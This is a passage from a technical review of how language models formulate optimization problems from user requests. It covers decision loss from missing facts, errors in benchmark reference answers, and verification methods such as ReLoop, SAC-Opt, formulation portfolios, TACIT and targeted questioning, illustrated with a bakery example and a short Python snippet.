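Nguyen and colleagues assume a fixed rule for breaking ties, which makes results repeatable, but the rule may pick the right plan by luck. A cautious tester can solve a second problem to find the lowest true value among all the plans tied for best on the extracted objective. For the baker, the plan with the lowest true value is all cakes, with a loss of £20. Reporting the highest true value as well shows how much the result depends on luck.

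Ties in the true objective don't affect this measure, because the tied plans have the same value. A simpler test that counts any difference from a reference plan as a mistake would wrongly penalise a solver for choosing a different but equally good plan.

### The cost of not knowing a fact

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure decision loss when the user leaves relevant facts unstated. They built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, scheduling staff and blending ingredients. In each task, a language model receives a short request and some incomplete records, while a simulated user knows several further facts, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The model can ask about specific objects before it submits a plan. They score the first plan against the true problem. The loss is 1 if the plan is unworkable, and otherwise it is the relative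 shortfall from the best plan, capped at 1.

They also assign each hidden fact a value, called its regret. Every possible plan has one loss if the fact holds and another if it doesn't, and the larger of the two is the plan's worst-case loss. The fact's regret is the smallest worst-case loss among all the plans. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and asking about the fact can't improve the decision.

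For the baker's staff limit, the safest plan is four batches of bread and six of cakes, which is optimal if the limit holds. If it doesn't, ten batches of cakes would earn £600, and the safest plan earns £80, or 13%, less. The regret of not knowing whether there is a limit is therefore 0.13, which is the loss for someone who suspects one and plays safe. A language model that leaves out the limit would recommend the ten batches of cakes and score 1.

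One of the tasks shows why a change in optimal value is a poor substitute for this calculation. A sweet maker's best profit today is $2,800. With the old price of glucose syrup in the records, it would appear to be $3,250, but the best blend does not change, so the regret is zero. With the old price of maltose, it would appear to be $5,110 and the best blend changes, but the regret is only 0.093.

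The value of a fact also depends on what else the planner knows. In a task with two vehicles, the 10:00 return has a regret of 0.353 for a planner who knows only the records, but 0.007 for one who knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for the first planner and 0.141 for the second.

Many of the facts that affect the best plan have "twins", which have the same form but concern another object and don't affect the plan. If a model's questions target only the relevant facts, they should uncover far more of those than of the twins. The table gives the results for the first plan.

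| Model | Unworkable plans | Average loss | Average loss when told every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

Missing information worsened every model's results more than its mistakes in writing and solving the problem did. The models showed only a weak preference for the facts that mattered, and none on 17 of the larger tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

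The average loss is very close to the share of unworkable plans. GPT-6.1 Sol's workable plans lost only about 5% on average, so nearly all of its average loss comes from the rule that gives unworkable plans a loss of 1. A rule based on repairs could give much lower losses and might rank the models differently.

Tang and colleagues describe the study as ongoing, and each model attempted each task once. They based the simulated user on 79 sessions in which 19 people played that role. When rejecting a wrong plan, these people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Mistakes are therefore easier to repair in tests with an ordinary simulated user than they would be with real people.

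### Errors in the reference answers

All of these measures except whether the code runs depend on a correct reference. Zhang and colleagues had a team of operations research specialists review three widely used collections four times over a month. The team found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification.

Not all of these problems had a wrong answer; the reference value was wrong in 25%, 20% and 6% of the problems, respectively. In OptMATH, the most common fault was missing data, which affected 29%. Some errors were simple. One problem about sending medical supplies between cities gave a minimum cost of 6, although two units can travel for 1 each and the third for 2, a total of 4. Another had a reference value of 472.3 but no feasible plan.

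A correct formulation fails value matching when the reference value is wrong, so a faultless model could score only about 75% on the original IndustryOR. After the corrections, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90%, depending on the collection. Published scores on the original versions can therefore greatly understate what a model can do.

Cleaning the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because teams clean it differently. The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for the first-attempt accuracy of two models on three cleaned versions of Mamo-Complex.

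| Who cleaned the collection | GPT-5 | SIRL-Gurobi32B |
|---|---|---|
| The OptiMind team | 87.9% | 63.8% |
| The SIRL team | 72.6% | 53.1% |
| A survey team | 65.8% | 83.1% |

GPT-5 is ahead by 24 percentage points on the first version and behind by 17 on the last.

Decision loss is harder to measure when a request has more than one reasonable reading. In one IndustryOR problem, a company makes products A and B, A takes four times as much storage space as B, and at most four units of A fit in the store. The OptiMind team changed the reference profit from £146.67 to £160 and presented the case as a confusion between whole numbers and fractions. But both values come from fractional plans. The profit is £160 if the storage limit applies to A alone, and £146.67 if B has to share the space. A plan's decision loss also depends on which reading is used, so a test of decision loss needs a reference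 based on a reading the user has confirmed.

### Error size, solver strength and loss

None of these studies measures how decision loss varies with the size of an extraction error across solvers of different strength. Refai and Ahmed measure the size of errors but don't score the plans under the true objective. Tang and colleagues do, but every model in their main comparison uses the same solver with the same time limit. *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn's study of genetic circuits, varies the amount of optimisation and measures the loss, but its inaccurate objective comes from a simulator and isn't extracted from a request by a language model.

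The protocol above would allow such a study. Researchers could insert errors of known size into reference formulations, solve each version with an exact solver, a solver stopped early and several heuristics, and measure the loss over many data sets. Because inserted errors may differ from the ones language models make, researchers would also need to sample real outputs and measure the size of each error in the same way.

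## Which checks find a costly error before the plan is used?

A correct reference formulation makes errors easy to find, but a baker with a new request doesn't have one. A check can use only the request, the extracted formulation, the solver and perhaps the user. Researchers have built several such checks, and each targets a different way that a small mistake leads to a bad plan.

### Changing an input and watching the result

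A missing constraint lets the solver choose plans that the user can't carry out. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing constraints by changing the numbers in a request. If the formulation contains the baker's staff limit, cutting staff time from 16 hours to almost nothing will wipe out the profit. If the profit doesn't change, the limit is probably missing.

1. A language model lists the constraints and objective terms that the request calls for, up to ten of each, and names the number that controls each one.
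2. A program changes one of these numbers drastically and solves the problem again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, and demands and revenues by 100.
3. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the item as missing and has the language model repair the code. It takes no action on changes of 5% to 30%. A larger change counts as evidence that the item is present, and so does a constraint test that makes the problem infeasible.

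This test can find errors that don't affect the current optimal value. Suppose the formulation omits the limit of eight batches on bread sales. The solver still reports the correct profit of £520. Cutting the limit to almost zero should lower the profit to about £480, but the reported profit stays at £520 because the formulation doesn't include the limit.

To test the method, Lian and colleagues wrote 190 stock-planning problems for retailers, with interacting rules on matters such as shelf life, storage and delivery times. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible plan for 91.1% of them but reached the correct optimal value for only one (0.5%), the widest gap among the five models. Opus 4.6 produced a feasible plan for 72.1% and the correct value for 22.6%.

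Some of the gap may come from the benchmark. The paper's example prompt gives each warehouse a fixed share of new stock, whereas the reference formulation lets the solver choose the split. The two can have different optimal values when storage is scarce, and no model solved any of the 40 problems in the two groups that include severe storage shortages. But this can't explain the whole gap, because in the basic group Opus 4.6 with ReLoop solved 19 of the 20 problems and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved one.

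ReLoop also makes the language model work in four stages (understand, formalise, write code, check) and uses the solver's error messages to repair code that fails. The table shows the share of correct optimal values as Lian and colleagues added each part. Mamo-Complex is an older collection of shorter problems.

| Parts in use | Opus 4.6, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2, retail | Opus 4.6, Mamo-Complex | DeepSeek-V3.2, Mamo-Complex |
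|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for code | 22.6% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Plus four stages | 31.1% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Plus repair of failed code | 31.1% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| Plus changed inputs | 31.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

Changing the inputs helped on the shorter problems, where it corrected 11 of Opus 4.6's answers and made two correct ones wrong, but it added nothing on the retail problems. With every part of ReLoop in use, all of Opus 4.6's retail formulations gave a feasible plan, but more than two-thirds were still wrong. The four stages can also lower a model's score. OptMATH, a model trained for optimisation, fell from 56.2% to 31.0% on Mamo-Complex with ReLoop because the new format clashed with its training.

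The input test detects whether a term is present, but not whether its size is right. If the language model writes £25 for bread instead of £40, multiplying the £25 by 100 still raises the optimal profit from £480 to more than £20,000, so the bread figure passes. The test can also fail a small term that is correct. Suppose the formulation for the bakery with 100 oven hours correctly includes the 40p an hour for cake boxes. Cutting that cost to almost nothing raises the optimal profit by only 2%, from £1,000 to £1,020, so ReLoop would treat the cost as missing. It would do the same if the cost really were missing, which is the error that loses the baker £20 a week.

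ReLoop can also undo the most valuable repairs, because it guards against bad ones by restoring the old code whenever a repair changes the optimal value by more than 4%. Adding the missing limit on bread sales leaves the value at £520, so ReLoop keeps that repair. Adding a missing staff limit lowers the value from £600 to £520, a 13% change, so under the published rule ReLoop would go back to the unworkable plan. Its output still includes the warning, so a person could act on it.

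### Turning the code back into words

A small error in wording, such as a lower limit in place of an upper one, can change the mathematical problem substantially. *SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such errors by translating the code back into words. A language model first splits the request into parameters, variables, constraints and an objective, and writes separate code for each constraint and for the objective. It then describes what each piece of code does and judges whether the description matches the original item. If they differ, the system rewrites only that piece, for up to five rounds.

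Suppose the code requires the baker to use at least 16 staff hours instead of at most 16. The solver returns ten batches of cakes and a profit of £600, with no error message. The description of the code would contain "at least 16 hours", which contradicts the original item.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on seven collections. Adding this correction to the pipeline raised accuracy by between 3.9 and 15.8 percentage points. With a program that measures how similar two sentences are, accuracy was about seven points lower on average, perhaps because such a program rates sentences as very similar when they differ only in "at most" and "at least".

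SAC-Opt compares the code with the extracted list, whereas the OptArgus detector compares the formulation with the request itself. SAC-Opt therefore can't detect that the staff limit is missing if it never reached the list. Zhang and colleagues reviewed three harder collections by hand and found extraction errors in 8 of 171 problems, mostly in parameters or variables. SAC-Opt doesn't compare parameter values either, and "Maximise total profit" accurately describes the code whether bread earns £25 or £40.

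The translation isn't fully independent, because the prompt that asks for a description of the code also contains the request and, as a guide to style and length, the original constraint. The prompt includes an instruction not to copy the constraint, but a model that has been given the code's intended behaviour may still miss what the code actually does.

### Producing several formulations

A single formulation of a request may contain an error, and the solver will favour any plan that the error makes look better than it is. Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, therefore give the user a portfolio of formulations to review. One language model writes many candidates and assigns each a probability, and another ranks them by how well they fit the request. Candidates are added to the portfolio from the top of the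 ranking until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

The guarantee assumes that a person could rank every possible formulation from best to worst. For a portfolio of *k* candidates, its *coverage* is the share of them that belong to the person's own top *k*. If the evaluator's ranking is identical to the person's, the coverage is 1, however poor the generator. If instead the generator never gives a worse formulation a higher probability than a better one, and α is below ½, then

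coverage > (1 − 2α)/*k*,

however poor the evaluator.

The top-*k* candidates that the portfolio leaves out have a total probability of at most α. The portfolio contains an equal number of candidates from outside the top *k*, and none of these is more probable than any of those left out, so their total is also at most α. The portfolio's total is at least 1 − α, so the candidates in both the portfolio and the top *k* have a total of at least 1 − 2α, and at least one such candidate must exist.

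The second guarantee is only slightly stronger than that. With α = 0.1 and eight candidates, the coverage must exceed 0.1, so one good candidate among the eight is enough, and the user still has to recognise it.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 25 problems, using GPT-5.4-nano to generate 50 candidates for each. GPT-5.4, which could see the reference solution, scored the candidates. The worst candidate in a portfolio tended to score higher than the worst in a random selection of the same size. No people ranked the candidates, so the test doesn't show whether users would choose well.

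If all the candidates share an omission, the portfolio can't reveal it. Suppose the language model writes only two versions of the bakery with 100 oven hours, omitting the cost of boxes 90% of the time and including it 10% of the time. With α = 0.1, the portfolio contains both versions if the evaluator ranks the correct one first, but only the wrong one otherwise. If the model never includes the cost of boxes, every candidate recommends cakes, and their agreement may make the user more confident in a bad plan. The theorem still holds, but its assumptions cover all possible formulations, while in practice the evaluator can rank only those that the generator has written.

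### Learning from corrected plans

Users often recognise a bad plan without being able to name the missing rule. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, use their corrections to repair the formulation. In their example, from September 2026, a manufacturer chooses how many motors, *x*, and machines, *y*, to make. Each machine needs a motor, but the formulation omits this rule:

- maximise 2*x* + 5*y*
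- subject to 2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 10 (production capacity)
- *x* + *y* ≤ 4 (handling capacity)
- *x* and *y* are whole numbers, zero or more

The solver recommends three machines and no motors, and the user changes this to two of each. Bouscary and colleagues warn that this correction doesn't identify the missing rule, because many constraints, or a change in the objective, would make the user's plan optimal. The table compares three repairs that fit the correction equally well. The last column shows the plan each repair produces if production capacity later rises to 18 and handling capacity to 6.

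| Repair | Plan with the original capacities (motors, machines) | Plan with the new capacities |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many motors as machines | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| At most two machines | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Value of a motor raised from 2 to 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |

The second repair now gives a workable plan worth 18 instead of 21. The third gives a plan for six machines with no motors, which repeats the original mistake on a larger scale.

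TACIT reduces this ambiguity by using many corrections and a language model's general knowledge. An optimiser searches for inequalities that every corrected plan satisfies but some of the current formulation's plans break. The language model turns these inequalities into meaningful rules. It also proposes new rules or variables with the numbers left blank, and an optimiser fits the numbers to the corrections.

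Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations, with 128 past cases for each. A repair counted as successful if its plans were feasible and within 1% of the best value in all 256 new cases. TACIT's average success rate with GPT-5.6 Sol was 64.2%, compared with 46.8% for the language model alone. The paper's headline figure of 78.9% is the share of formulations that TACIT repaired in at least one of five runs.

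The corrections came from the true formulations, not from real users, and were optimal in the main test. When corrections could be up to 5% worse than optimal, the success rate fell by 4.8 points. A more basic limit is that users correct only plans they can see are wrong. If the objective undervalues a baker's bread, the baker sees nothing wrong with the plan and may never correct it.

### Correcting the request first

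Sometimes the language model translates the request faithfully but the request is wrong. A production planner might report normal capacity and forget scheduled overtime, so the solver recommends paying another firm for work the factory could do itself. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an attempt to correct such descriptions before anyone writes a formulation.

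The AMAO system looks for signs of doubt, such as "approximately", and for conflicting statements. If a user gives a budget of "approximately 80" and another sentence contains the exact total, it can use that total. A separate check then decides whether the text supports only one correction for each problem. If it doesn't, the system asks the user, and it refers the case to a person if the answers don't resolve the problem.

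She and colleagues used language models to generate 414 faulty test descriptions with 1,128 errors. Only 91 descriptions contained enough information to resolve every problem in them. After special training, Qwen3-32B repaired 86.8% of the errors from the text alone, up from 43.8%. The share of correct optimal values rose from 32.5% to 60.4%.

That repair rate looks too high to have come from the text alone. If each of the other 323 descriptions contained at least one error that couldn't be corrected from the text, then at most 805 of the 1,128 errors, or 71%, could be. The trained model probably guessed some of the rest correctly, perhaps because it had learned how the benchmark alters numbers. Such guesses may be less reliable with real users.

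Asking several people to describe a problem can help more than generating several formulations from one description, because one person may remember a fact that another forgot. If a description omits a fact, even 50 formulations generated from it can all lack that fact. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.1 solved more problems when given three faulty descriptions of the same problem than when given one.

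### Asking only when the answer matters

AMAO asks a question when the text leaves a fact unclear, even if the answer wouldn't change the plan. A pipeline can use the solver to ask fewer, more useful questions. Suppose the language model writes £25 for bread in the original bakery, based on a vague remark. The solver then returns a plan of eight batches of cakes, for £480 a day.

1. Give each guessed number a plausible range. The range might come from past records, the user's wording or disagreement between several extracted formulations.
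2. Check whether the plan changes within that range. The solver reports that this plan stays optimal until bread exceeds £30, or until cakes fall below £50.
3. If the plan changes, calculate the current plan's decision loss at each end of the range. For a linear objective, the largest loss is always at an end of the range.
4. Ask the user if that loss is large enough to justify a question. Here the threshold is £10 a day.

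After the solver has found the first plan, a few lines of code calculate the losses for a range of £20 to £45:

```python
plan = (b.X, c.X)
for p in (20, 45):
    m.setObjective(p*b + 60*c, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
    m.optimize()
    print(p, m.ObjVal - (p*plan[0] + 60*plan[1]))
```

The code prints a loss of £0 at £20 and £60 at £45. The table includes other possible ranges.

| Guessed number | Plausible range | Does the plan change? | Largest loss per day | Ask? |
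|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake profit, £60 | £55 to £65 | No | £0 | No |
| Bread profit, £25 | £22 to £28 | No | £0 | No |
| Bread profit, £25 | £22 to £31 | Yes | £4 | No |
| Bread profit, £25 | £20 to £45 | Yes | £60 | Yes |

Several numbers can also be wrong at once. If bread earns £45 and cakes earn £55, the loss is £70, so the pipeline should test combinations of the ends of the ranges. Two guessed numbers have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so a longer formulation would need a search for the worst combination. For guessed numbers in constraints, the pipeline must also check whether the plan stays workable, as a robust counterpart does.

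The average benefit of asking differs from the largest loss. If every bread profit from £20 to £45 is equally likely, the current plan loses an average of £18 a day. Making four batches of bread and six of cakes would reduce that average to £8, so a baker who can't find the figure should switch to that plan. Finding the figure would then save the remaining £8 a day on average.

Like a robust plan, the check depends on a range that includes the true profit. With a range of £22 to £28, the pipeline would display no question and the baker would lose £40 a day. With the range of £20 to £45, it displays the question "How much profit do you make on a batch of bread?" The baker checks the accounts and answers £40, and the solver changes the plan to four batches of bread and six of cakes.
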